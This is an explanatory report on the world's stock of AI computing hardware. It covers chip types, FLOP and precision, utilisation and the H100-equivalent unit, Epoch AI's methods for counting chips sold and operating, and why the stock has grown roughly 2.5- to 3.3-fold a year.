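# Growth of computing hardware and the pace of AI progress

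## What counts as AI hardware, and how is its capacity measured?

AI companies train and run their systems on specialised computer chips. The world's supply of these chips has grown very fast since 2022, and many forecasts of AI progress depend on how much further it will grow. More chips let a developer train larger models and run more copies of the ones it already has, though how far this speeds up AI is disputed. People in the field use *compute* to mean both computing power and the amount of calculation done with it.

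A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Training means adjusting the parameters until the outputs are good, and inference means running the finished model. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, fragments that average a little less than a word.

### Processors

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip in every laptop and server. It has relatively few but powerful cores, each of which can run its own program and switch quickly between unrelated jobs. The Business Engineer's *The Agentic CPU Turn* lists 256 cores for AMD's EPYC Venice server chip. The graphics processing unit (GPU) began as a chip for drawing video-game images, which requires repeating the same small calculation for millions of pixels. GPU designers gave up most of a CPU core's flexibility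 to fit far more arithmetic circuits on the chip. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 16,896 circuits for 32-bit arithmetic and 528 "tensor cores" that only multiply blocks of numbers together.

Neural networks suit this design because most of their work is matrix multiplication. To compute one layer of a network, the processor multiplies each input by a parameter and adds up the products, and it repeats this for every output. No output in the layer depends on another, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic circuits can work on thousands of them at once. GPUs also read their memory much faster than CPUs do. TechRadar's *Kioxia says enterprise SSDs can serve as a viable alternative to HBM* reports that in one rack of Nvidia's GB200 system, the 72 GPUs have a combined memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second and the 36 CPUs have 14, or about 8 per GPU and 0.4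 per CPU. The CPUs act as hosts, loading data and scheduling the GPUs' work. Researchers had tried neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s, but most of the field followed after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two gaming GPUs and won that year's ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

Custom AI chips, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium, leave out the graphics functions. This saves silicon and power on matrix arithmetic but makes the chips little use for anything else. Some are more specialized still. Google now has one TPU for training and another for inference, and OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip with the chipmaker Broadcom for inference alone. Business Today's *OpenAI reveals how Jalapeño Chip performs, wider deployment coming in 2027* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Jalapeño did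 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems OpenAI compared it with.

The definition of "AI hardware" is partly a matter of convenience. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, covers only dedicated data-centre chips from the largest designers. It leaves out gaming GPUs, although people also use them for AI. For example, *LLMQ* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on a single gaming card in about half an hour. The omission matters little for questions about the most capable models, because their developers need tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them.

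### Operations, number formats and memory

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A training run takes a certain number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can do each second. Many papers write "FLOPs" for both quantities.

That speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. A 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits and a 16-bit format about three. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so developers give each small block of these numbers a shared scaling factor. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits because rounding errors build up over many steps. Neural networks can use much coarser arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*,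 the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further.

The H100 fits that rule between 16 bits (989 trillion FLOP/s) and 8 bits (1,979 trillion). At 32 bits it reaches only 67 trillion, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic does not use the tensor cores. Nvidia's H100 datasheet gives a higher 8-bit speed, 3,958 trillion FLOP/s, marked with an asterisk. In a footnote to an earlier edition, Nvidia (2024) explains that the starred speeds assume "sparsity" and are half as high without it. Sparsity here means that two of every four parameters are zero, so the chip can skip them. Most large training runs do not use sparsity, so the lower, "dense" speed is the one that applies to them.

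Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move numbers between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. An H100 moves 3.35 terabytes a second, and at its dense 8-bit speed it can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one 8-bit number. Each use of a number takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip must use each number almost 300 times to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Training meets this condition fairly easily because it processes many thousands of tokens together with the same parameters. Inference often does not, and memory bandwidth then limits how fast a model can answer.

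### From peak speed to useful speed

Utilisation is the share of peak speed a real task achieves. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines it as the operations per second the model requires, divided by the combined peak of all the chips in use. The definition excludes work the model does not strictly need, such as recalculating results that did not fit in memory.

Part of the gap between peak and actual speed arises because the advertised peak is hard to reach even on simple work. *LLMQ* timed a single large matrix multiplication, about the easiest job for a GPU, on Nvidia's L40S and reached three quarters of the advertised speed. Real training is slower still. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that trained language models on filtered data, measured 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, or 56% of the 16-bit peak, and cites a practical ceiling of 794.5 trillion for that chip.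 Chips also have to exchange results, which takes a larger share of the time as clusters grow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 57% for a 7-billion-parameter model on 8 of Nvidia's older A100s and 45% for a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 of them. It also says that scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can slow it two- or threefold.

Newer chips do not necessarily do better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on Nvidia's B300, or 18% including the slow minutes after each restart. Its model activates only some of its parameters for each token, which saves arithmetic but tends to keep chips less busy, and this may explain part of the shortfall. Better software can recover some of it. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training, an industry speed test, tuning alone raised results on unchanged Nvidia hardware by 20 to 85%,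 according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. It is therefore reasonable to assume 35% for a large run, though the true figure could plausibly be half that or one and a half times that.

### The H100-equivalent

Adding up different kinds of chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed divided by that of one H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because the major developers now use that precision widely for training and inference, and it calls the unit an imperfect proxy.

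The choice of format matters because chips do not all gain speed in the same proportion as they lose precision. Epoch AI also uses an alternative unit, bit-operations per second, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits. An H100 scores the same on this measure at 16 bits as at 8, but the B300's speed does not scale so evenly. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* puts the B300's dense 4-bit speed at 13,500 trillion FLOP/s, while Nvidia's datasheet lists no 4-bit speed for the H100. An H100 has to do 4-bit work at its 8-bit speed or slower, so for developers who can use 4 bits, a B300 is equivalent to far more H100s than its H100e figure indicates.

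Memory makes a bigger difference. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic capacity as an H100 but more and faster memory. It therefore counts as exactly one H100e, but it produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens a second as an H100 on a 70-billion-parameter model, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for Epoch AI that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that on this index the GB300, a B300 in a tightly linked rack of 72, has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100. Its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. B300s in groups of eight have roughly half the GB300's inference capacity per chip.

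| Basis of comparison | H100s that one B300 or GB300 is worth | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 2.3 | *Beam Model Technical Report*, Nvidia |
| Peak 8-bit speed (the H100e) | 2.5 | Nexithon Technologies |
| Peak 4-bit speed, against the H100's 8-bit speed | 6.8 | SemiAnalysis, Nvidia |
| Modelled inference capacity | 25 | Nexithon Technologies |

The last row comes from a model of a demanding workload in which an AI agent keeps about 262,000 tokens of context in memory and adds about 1,000 with each request. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), notes that when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. If H100s fall equally short, the ratio stays at 25. If they don't fall short at all, it drops to about 12, still five times the ratio measured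 in H100e. The H100e is a fair unit for training and rough totals, but it understates how much newer chips add to inference capacity.

### Stock and shipments

The stock of AI hardware is all the AI chips in existence at a given time, roughly 20 million by late 2025 by Epoch AI's count. Shipments are the new chips that reach customers in a given period. The two can grow at different rates, and headlines often confuse them. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that shipments have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The findings are compatible because the longer period includes a surge in sales in 2023.

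Neither quantity measures how many chips are running. Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, and some then sit unused until a building or a power connection is ready. It also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Sales have grown so quickly that old chips make up a small part of the total, so the delay in switching on new ones is probably the larger source of error.

### How much compute a training run takes

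A simple rule connects the size of a model to the compute needed to train it:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then runs backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, a ratio that *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) treats as standard, and so adds 4 FLOP. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count. The rule leaves out the operations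 that compare tokens with one another, which made up about 2% of the total in the Beam model's main training run and take a larger share when texts are long.

With the compute known, the time follows from the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but outside estimates put the run at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer repeated it on 100,000 H100s, each with a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 35% utilisation:

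100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 570,000 seconds, or about 6.6 days

The run would take 4.1 days at *Deep Ignorance*'s 56% utilisation and 11 days at the Beam model's 21%. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve these times if utilisation stayed the same, which it may not.

### What developers use compute for

Developers use their chips for three things: training the models they finish, research experiments, and inference. Research experiments include smaller runs that test a new design or a different mix of data, as well as large runs that fail. Inference serves both paying customers and the developer's own staff. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that Epoch AI estimates these uses separately for the leading developers. Epoch AI also separates the compute a company uses from the compute it owns, since many developers rent.

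The boundaries between uses are not sharp. In the later stages of training, a model typically generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed, so a training run includes a lot of inference. General-purpose GPUs can also switch between uses within hours, whereas a chip like Jalapeño cannot usefully train a large model. A count of H100e is therefore an upper limit on what a developer could put into a single training run, and the real amount may be far smaller.

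Extra hardware can affect the pace of AI progress in two ways. Developers can use it for larger or more numerous training runs and experiments, which may yield better models. They can also run more copies of their existing models, or run each copy faster, to get more work done at the same level of ability. If some of that work is AI research, it can help developers build better models.

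## How much computing hardware exists?

Nobody keeps a register of the world's computers, so every figure for the total is an estimate. Researchers can multiply the number of each type of device in use by its speed, or divide total spending on hardware by its price. The first estimates covered every kind of computer, while more recent ones cover only the chips that matter for AI.

### Counting all computers

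In 2012, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López published an inventory that covered 60 categories of technology from 1986 to 2007. They measured computing power in instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic step of a program. According to *Global computing capacity*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, they found that the world total rose from 7.3 × 10¹⁴ instructions per second in 1986 to about 2 × 10²⁰ in 2007. The capacity of general-purpose computers, such as PCs and servers, grew by 61% a year. The capacity of the application-specific devices they studied, which included GPUs, grew by 86% a year and by 2007 was 32 times that of general-purpose computers.

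In 2014 the researcher Vipul Naik used these figures to estimate that all the world's computers, running at full capacity, could perform 10²² to 10²⁴ operations a second. AI Impacts rejected that range because the world could not have paid for so much hardware. The cheapest hardware it knew of, GPUs, cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s in 2015. If a chip lasts three years, that is $1 a year, so keeping 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s in service would cost $10¹³ to $10¹⁵ a year. This would have been 13% to 1,300% of world output, which was about $8 × 10¹³. Grace (2016) made a similar comparison with the world's wealth and found that, after allowing for growth since Naik's estimate, computers would have made up 40% to 4,000% of it.

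AI Impacts then estimated the total from spending on hardware. People spent between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion on hardware in 2015, which at $3 per billion FLOP/s buys 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Three years of such purchases total 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Spending had probably been lower in the earlier years, and much hardware is not the cheapest kind, so AI Impacts lowered the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10¹⁹. It then raised the bottom to 2 × 10²⁰, because Hilbert and López had found that much in 2007 and the stock had presumably not shrunk. The final range for the end of 2015 was 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, at a cost of 0.3% to 1.9% of world output.

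If the range is right, computing power grew by at most 25% a year after 2007, down from 61% to 86% a year over the previous two decades. Grace could not explain the slowdown. It may partly reflect too high a price estimate, $3 per billion FLOP/s. Nvidia's GTX 980, a gaming card launched in 2014, cost $549 and had a peak speed of about 4.6 trillion FLOP/s, or $0.12 per billion. At that price, 10²² FLOP/s would cost only about 0.5% of world output a year, and the spending argument would rule out only the upper part of Naik's range. Most hardware spending does not go on gaming cards, so the truth probably lies between the two estimates. AI Impacts has since marked its page as out of date and possibly wrong even for 2015.

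AI Impacts' later estimate, in *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), left out CPUs. For GPUs, it multiplied consulting firms' figures for yearly sales by the 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar in each year, then subtracted the GPUs that had probably failed. For TPUs, its only solid figure was the 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that Google reported for a data centre in Oklahoma, and it made assumptions about six other sites. The total was about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 × 10²¹ to 7.8 × 10²¹, and TPUs contributed less than 1% of it.

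Very little of this hardware was in data centres. The sales figures seem to include the graphics processors built into laptops and other consumer devices. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 920,000 data-centre GPUs between January 2022 and March 2023. Their combined speed at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic was roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than 1% of AI Impacts' total. A count of all GPUs is therefore a poor guide to how much hardware an AI developer could buy or rent.

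### How Epoch AI counts AI chips

Epoch AI's count covers six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company. It starts in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the computing power. None of the six regularly publishes how many of each chip it sells, so Epoch AI has to infer the numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a different procedure for each company, and the one for Nvidia has four steps:

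1. Take Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing products, which it reports every quarter. In the year to January 2025 this was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of it came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.
2. Divide the revenue among chip models, mostly by using what executives say when they present the results. For example, Blackwell, the generation after the H100, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up "nearly 70%" of computing revenue in the next.
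3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price, which Epoch AI pieces together from press reports and analysts. It uses $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2024, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell chip in a GB200 system.
4. Multiply the number of chips by the speed of each to get H100e.

This gave about 541,000 B300s for the third quarter of 2025, worth about $23 billion at $43,000 each. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so together they added 1.37 million H100e.

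The third step is the weakest. Nvidia sells some of its GPUs inside complete servers, so the revenue includes other parts, and dividing it by the price of a bare GPU would give too many chips. Epoch AI accounts for this by running the calculation many times with prices drawn from wide ranges. Most of the 90% intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch AI also reports in its *Changelog* that it found a bug that had applied higher prices than intended to 2024 and 2025, which made the number of chips too low.

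Nvidia's own figures also provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation, called Hopper, and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals are only about 2% apart, but the model has more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells. Because a Blackwell is so much faster, using Huang's numbers would add roughly 0.9 million H100e, or about 5% of the world's stock at that time. This is close for an indirect method, and it is the main reason to trust the overall count.

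Google's chips take more guesswork because Google uses them itself and publishes no sales. Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished TPUs, reports its revenue from AI chips, and about two thirds of that comes from custom processors. Epoch AI subtracts what other customers paid, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for TPUs in 2024 and about $12 billion in 2025. It then estimates the price of each TPU from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin of around 60%, which gives about $12,000 for the seventh generation. One research firm had put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same money bought 50% more chips.

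Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates for Amazon, and one of them proved far too high. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon's total deliveries of Trainium2 were 2.5 million. It based this on satellite images and company statements about two large sites, and on an assumption about what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. In a note in its data table, Epoch AI wrote that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. On 5 February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that number. The overestimate of 1.1 million chips was large for Amazon, but it equals about 740,000 H100e, less than 4% of the world's stock. Amazon's figure removes most of the uncertainty about Trainium2. However, Epoch AI still leaves out the newer Trainium3, and it can place Amazon's 2024 deliveries of older chips only somewhere between 200,000 and 1 million.

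For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts, who disagree widely. The US Commerce Department put the company's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips and SemiAnalysis put it at 805,000, though the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI sides with SemiAnalysis because its estimate is much more detailed. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives Epoch AI's estimates for the last quarter of 2025, which come to about 4.5 million H100e for these five designers:

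| Designer | Shipments in Q4 2025 (H100e) | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | Quarterly revenue, Huang's totals | Average prices |
| Google | 976,000 | Broadcom's revenue | Cost and mix of TPU versions |
| AMD | 226,000 | GPU revenue disclosed for 2024 | Later split between GPUs and CPUs |
| Amazon | 221,000 | Amazon's total for Trainium2 | Timing of deliveries, Trainium3 |
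| Huawei | 132,000 | Analysts' estimates | Fourfold disagreement on 2025 output |

### Chips sold and chips operating

Companies had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of them during that year. An older figure of 15 million, which still circulates, comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It announced the first version of the count in January 2026, before Nvidia and Broadcom had reported most of their sales for the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that the chips in that earlier count would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Cooling, networking and other data center overheads would need about as much again.

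Some of the 20 million H100e were still waiting for installation at the end of 2025. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the operating stock by assuming a fixed delay between a chip's sale and its first use. If the delay is one quarter, only chips sold by the end of September were operating at the end of the year, about 16 million H100e. If it is two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. Each quarter of delay lowers the estimate by about 4 million because sales have been growing so quickly that a large part of the stock is always new.

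There is little evidence on how long chips take to go from sale to operation. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI notes that the full delay may be longer, because Nvidia can record a sale when it ships GPUs to a server manufacturer, before any cloud company receives them. CoreWeave also specialises in this work, so other companies may take longer. The operating stock at the end of 2025 was therefore probably between 12 and 16 million H100e, and any calculation of what AI developers could have done with the world's hardware should use that range instead of 20 million.

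Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e and twice the computing power it had shipped in the second. It also reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended in September 2026, the stock had reached about 42 million H100e by then. Quarterly sales were 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and assuming they kept growing at their recent rate of 2.5-fold a year also gives a stock of about 42 million. The two estimates are not independent, since both growth rates come from the same sales data, but a figure of around 40 million is reasonable. Hardly any of this stock was Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not booked any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

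### The stock in operations per second

At the H100's dense 8-bit speed, the chips sold by the end of 2025 had a combined peak of

20,000,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²² operations per second

The operating part could perform between 2.4 × 10²² and 3.2 × 10²² FLOP a second, and the estimated stock of September 2026 could perform about 8 × 10²². At 16 bits these figures halve. If all 16 million H100e in operation worked together at 16 bits and 35% utilisation, they would perform about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP a second, enough to repeat GPT-4's training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about an hour. No developer could do this, since the chips belong to many owners and sit in data centres all over the world.

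| Date | Hardware | Operations per second | Type of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | All computers | 7 × 10¹⁴ | Instructions |
| 2007 | All computers | 2 × 10²⁰ | Instructions |
| End of 2015 | All computers | 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ | FLOP |
| Early 2023 | All GPUs and TPUs | 4 × 10²¹ | Mostly 32-bit |
| End of 2025 | AI chips sold | 4 × 10²² | 8-bit |
| September 2026 | AI chips sold (extrapolated) | 8 × 10²² | 8-bit |

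The table's rows do not form a trend, because they cover different hardware and different kinds of operation. The AI chips in Epoch AI's data had a combined speed of about 8 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second in March 2023, or 400,000 H100e. By this measure, AI hardware grew about 50-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, whereas the table might suggest tenfold growth.

### What the count leaves out

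Epoch AI's count leaves out some AI chips, including those designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI thinks all the designers it leaves out together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It describes its research on most of them as limited, and it bases this estimate partly on the argument that people in the industry would have noticed another seller as big as AMD.

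Gaming GPUs are the most useful of the other hardware omitted. Nvidia has earned close to 90% of its recent revenue from data centres, but gaming's small share of revenue understates what the cards can do. The RTX 4090, launched in 2022 at $1,599, has at least a sixth of an H100's dense 8-bit speed for about a sixteenth of the price. However, it has only 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and no fast link to other cards. Because of these limits, and because most gaming cards are in people's homes, they add little that the leading developers could use.

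Phones and CPUs matter less for AI than their theoretical computing power suggests. Apple claims 35 trillion operations a second for the AI circuits of the iPhone 15 Pro. A billion such phones could perform 3.5 × 10²² operations a second, almost as many as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. But most phones are slower, and even this one has only 8 gigabytes of memory and a battery that would soon run down. It can run a small model for its owner, but a developer could not pool millions of them to do the work of a data centre. CPUs would also add little, because the rest of the chip industry has less revenue than one might expect. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in about $200 billion in 2025, when worldwide sales of all semiconductors were about $800 billion.

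Estimates based on chip sales already include most smuggled chips. When an Nvidia GPU reaches China in breach of US export rules, Nvidia has normally sold it to a buyer outside China first, and the sale appears in its revenue. Smuggling can distort estimates of how much hardware each country has, but it does not change the world total.

### How long chips last

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, though it gives a typical lifespan of 3 to 6 years and acknowledges that some chips from 2022 may already be out of use. AI Impacts found little data on lifespans. Its central assumption, a mean of 6 years with a standard deviation of 1.5, comes from anecdotal claims about how long GPUs survive heavy and moderate use. Its pessimistic assumption, a mean of 3 years, comes from a study of Titan, an American supercomputer built in 2012. Titan is weak evidence about today's chips because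 it was a single machine with GPUs several generations older than the H100.

How long chips last hardly affects the total. Only about 0.3 million of the 20 million H100e date from 2022, and another 1.3 million from 2023. If owners had scrapped all of these chips by the end of 2025, the stock would have been 8% smaller. Applying AI Impacts' two lifespans to Epoch AI's quarterly sales also suggests small losses. With a mean life of 6 years, less than 0.2% of the computing power sold since 2022 would have been lost by the end of 2025. With a mean life of 3 years, about 10% would have been. The delay in switching on new chips reduces the computing power in use by at least twice as much as even the 3-year lifespan does.

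Owners may also retire chips that still work. According to Epoch AI, a B300 does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as the older A100. A company that cannot get more electricity for its data centre can more than double its computing power by replacing its A100s with B300s. A company with spare electricity has little reason to switch off its A100s, since it has already paid for them.

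Losses stay this small only while sales keep growing fast. If sales levelled off and chips lasted five years, owners would eventually have to replace a fifth of the stock every year to keep it from shrinking.

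## How fast is the stock growing, and why?

Companies bought about 13 million of the world's 20 million H100e in 2025, so the stock nearly tripled in a year. Most of the increase came from higher spending, and the rest from chips that do more arithmetic per dollar.

### The trend

The growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 that Epoch AI estimates, a doubling every seven months, has a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI did not fit this trend to the stock itself. It took the H100e sold in each quarter and fitted a straight line to their logarithms:

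ln(H100e sold in quarter t) = a + b × t

Anything that grows by the same percentage every quarter forms a straight line on such a plot and grows by a factor of e^(4b) each year. Growth of 3.3-fold a year corresponds to a b of about 0.30, or a 35% rise in sales every quarter. The confidence interval reflects only how far the quarters scatter around the line, not errors in the prices Epoch AI assumes. Those errors matter less for growth than for totals. If every assumed price were 20% too high, the count of chips would be too low by the same proportion in every quarter, and the growth rate would not change.

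The trend does not depend on the designers that enter the data only in 2024, whose late addition could make growth look faster than it was. Fitting the same kind of line to Nvidia's and Google's sales alone, from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, gives growth of about 3.5-fold a year.

If sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. But sales growth has slowed. Nvidia and Google together sold more than four times as many H100e in 2023 as in 2022, and about three times as many in 2024 as in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. Stock growth has slowed too. The stock grew about 2.9-fold during 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives 2.6-fold for the most recent year of data. The 3.3-fold figure therefore describes 2022 to 2025 fairly well but is too high for a forecast, and 2.5-fold is a better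 starting point. Inference capacity has grown faster. Epoch AI's index that includes memory and the links between chips rose 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit arithmetic capacity rose 2.6-fold.

Even the slower rate is far above any in the earlier history of computing. Hilbert and López's growth rates for 1986 to 2007 imply that capacity doubled every 17 months for general-purpose computers and every 13 months for application-specific devices. AI chips have grown faster partly because they started from a small base and spending could shift to them from other kinds of hardware, which was not possible for computers as a whole.

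### Why chips get faster

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 41% a year. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described the trend in 1965 as a doubling every year and revised it to every two years in 1975. Transistors are the switches that make up a chip's circuits, and manufacturers fit more of them on a chip mainly by making them smaller.

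For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage. If a manufacturer shrinks the transistor's dimensions and voltage to 70%, the energy falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 34%. The transistor can also switch about 1.4 times as often, so its power falls to about half. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip uses the same power as before but does almost three times as much switching.

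This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005. Below a certain voltage, a transistor no longer switches off properly and leaks current, so designers could not keep lowering the voltage. Higher clock speeds then meant more heat. Intel's fastest desktop CPUs had gone from 66 million cycles a second in 1993 to 3.8 billion in 2004. Two decades later, the fastest ran at only about 6 billion. CPU designers used their extra transistors for more cores instead, which help only when a program can divide its work among them. Neural network computations are easy to divide, so GPUs kept gaining from extra transistors after single CPU cores had nearly stopped getting faster.

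Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the 16-bit speed of AI chips has risen by 36% a year. He attributes this to more transistors, other improvements in manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. The following table compares four generations of Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's transistor counts and Epoch AI's prices and power ratings:

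| Chip | First shipped | Transistors | Maximum power | 8-bit speed (H100e) | Approximate price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 54 billion | 400 W | 0.32 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 700 W | 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 billion | 1,200 W | 2.5 | $37,000 | $15,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 208 billion | 1,400 W | 2.5 | $43,000 | $17,000 |

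The A100 and the H100 are each a single piece of silicon, or die, of a little over 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. To go further, Nvidia built the B200 from two dies in one package, each with 104 billion transistors. Between mid-2020 and late 2024, the number of transistors per die nearly doubled, growing about 16% a year, which is well short of Moore's law, while the number per package grew about 36% a year, which is close to it. Shrinking transistors still helps, but much of the recent increase comes from using more silicon, which costs more to make.

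The B200 is also eight times as fast as the A100, with less than four times as many transistors. This is partly because it draws three times as much power, and partly because Nvidia has devoted more of each chip to the tensor cores. The B300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H200 at 8-bit arithmetic, but only about 20% faster at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which does not use the tensor cores (80 trillion operations a second compared with 67 trillion, according to Epoch AI).

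Developers have also gained speed by moving to lower-precision arithmetic, but the 3.3-fold trend includes almost none of these gains. The H100e always counts 8-bit speed, so it does not rise when developers switch to a lower-precision format.

The size of the stock depends more on price-performance than on the speed of a single chip, because a buyer with a fixed budget can buy more of a slower chip. Epoch AI found that leading AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, based on the inflation-adjusted launch price of a complete eight-GPU server divided by eight. Its older study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.95 years for the top GPUs of each period and every 2.07 years for the models that researchers typically used. These rates equal 26% and 40% a year, so 30% is a reasonable middle value, somewhat slower than Moore's law.

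Progress is uneven from year to year. In the table, the price of an H100e falls by about 40% from the H100 to the B200, then rises by 16% with the B300. Buyers of the B300 paid for more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100e does not measure.

### Spending and price-performance together

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five of the largest data-centre operators, often called hyperscalers. Their combined capex has grown by about 70% a year since March 2023 and approached $500 billion in 2025. If that trend continued, it would reach $770 billion in 2026, although company statements and analysts' forecasts suggested somewhat slower growth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in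 June that spending was still in line with the projection.

If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power, the computing power bought each year should grow by a factor of

1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

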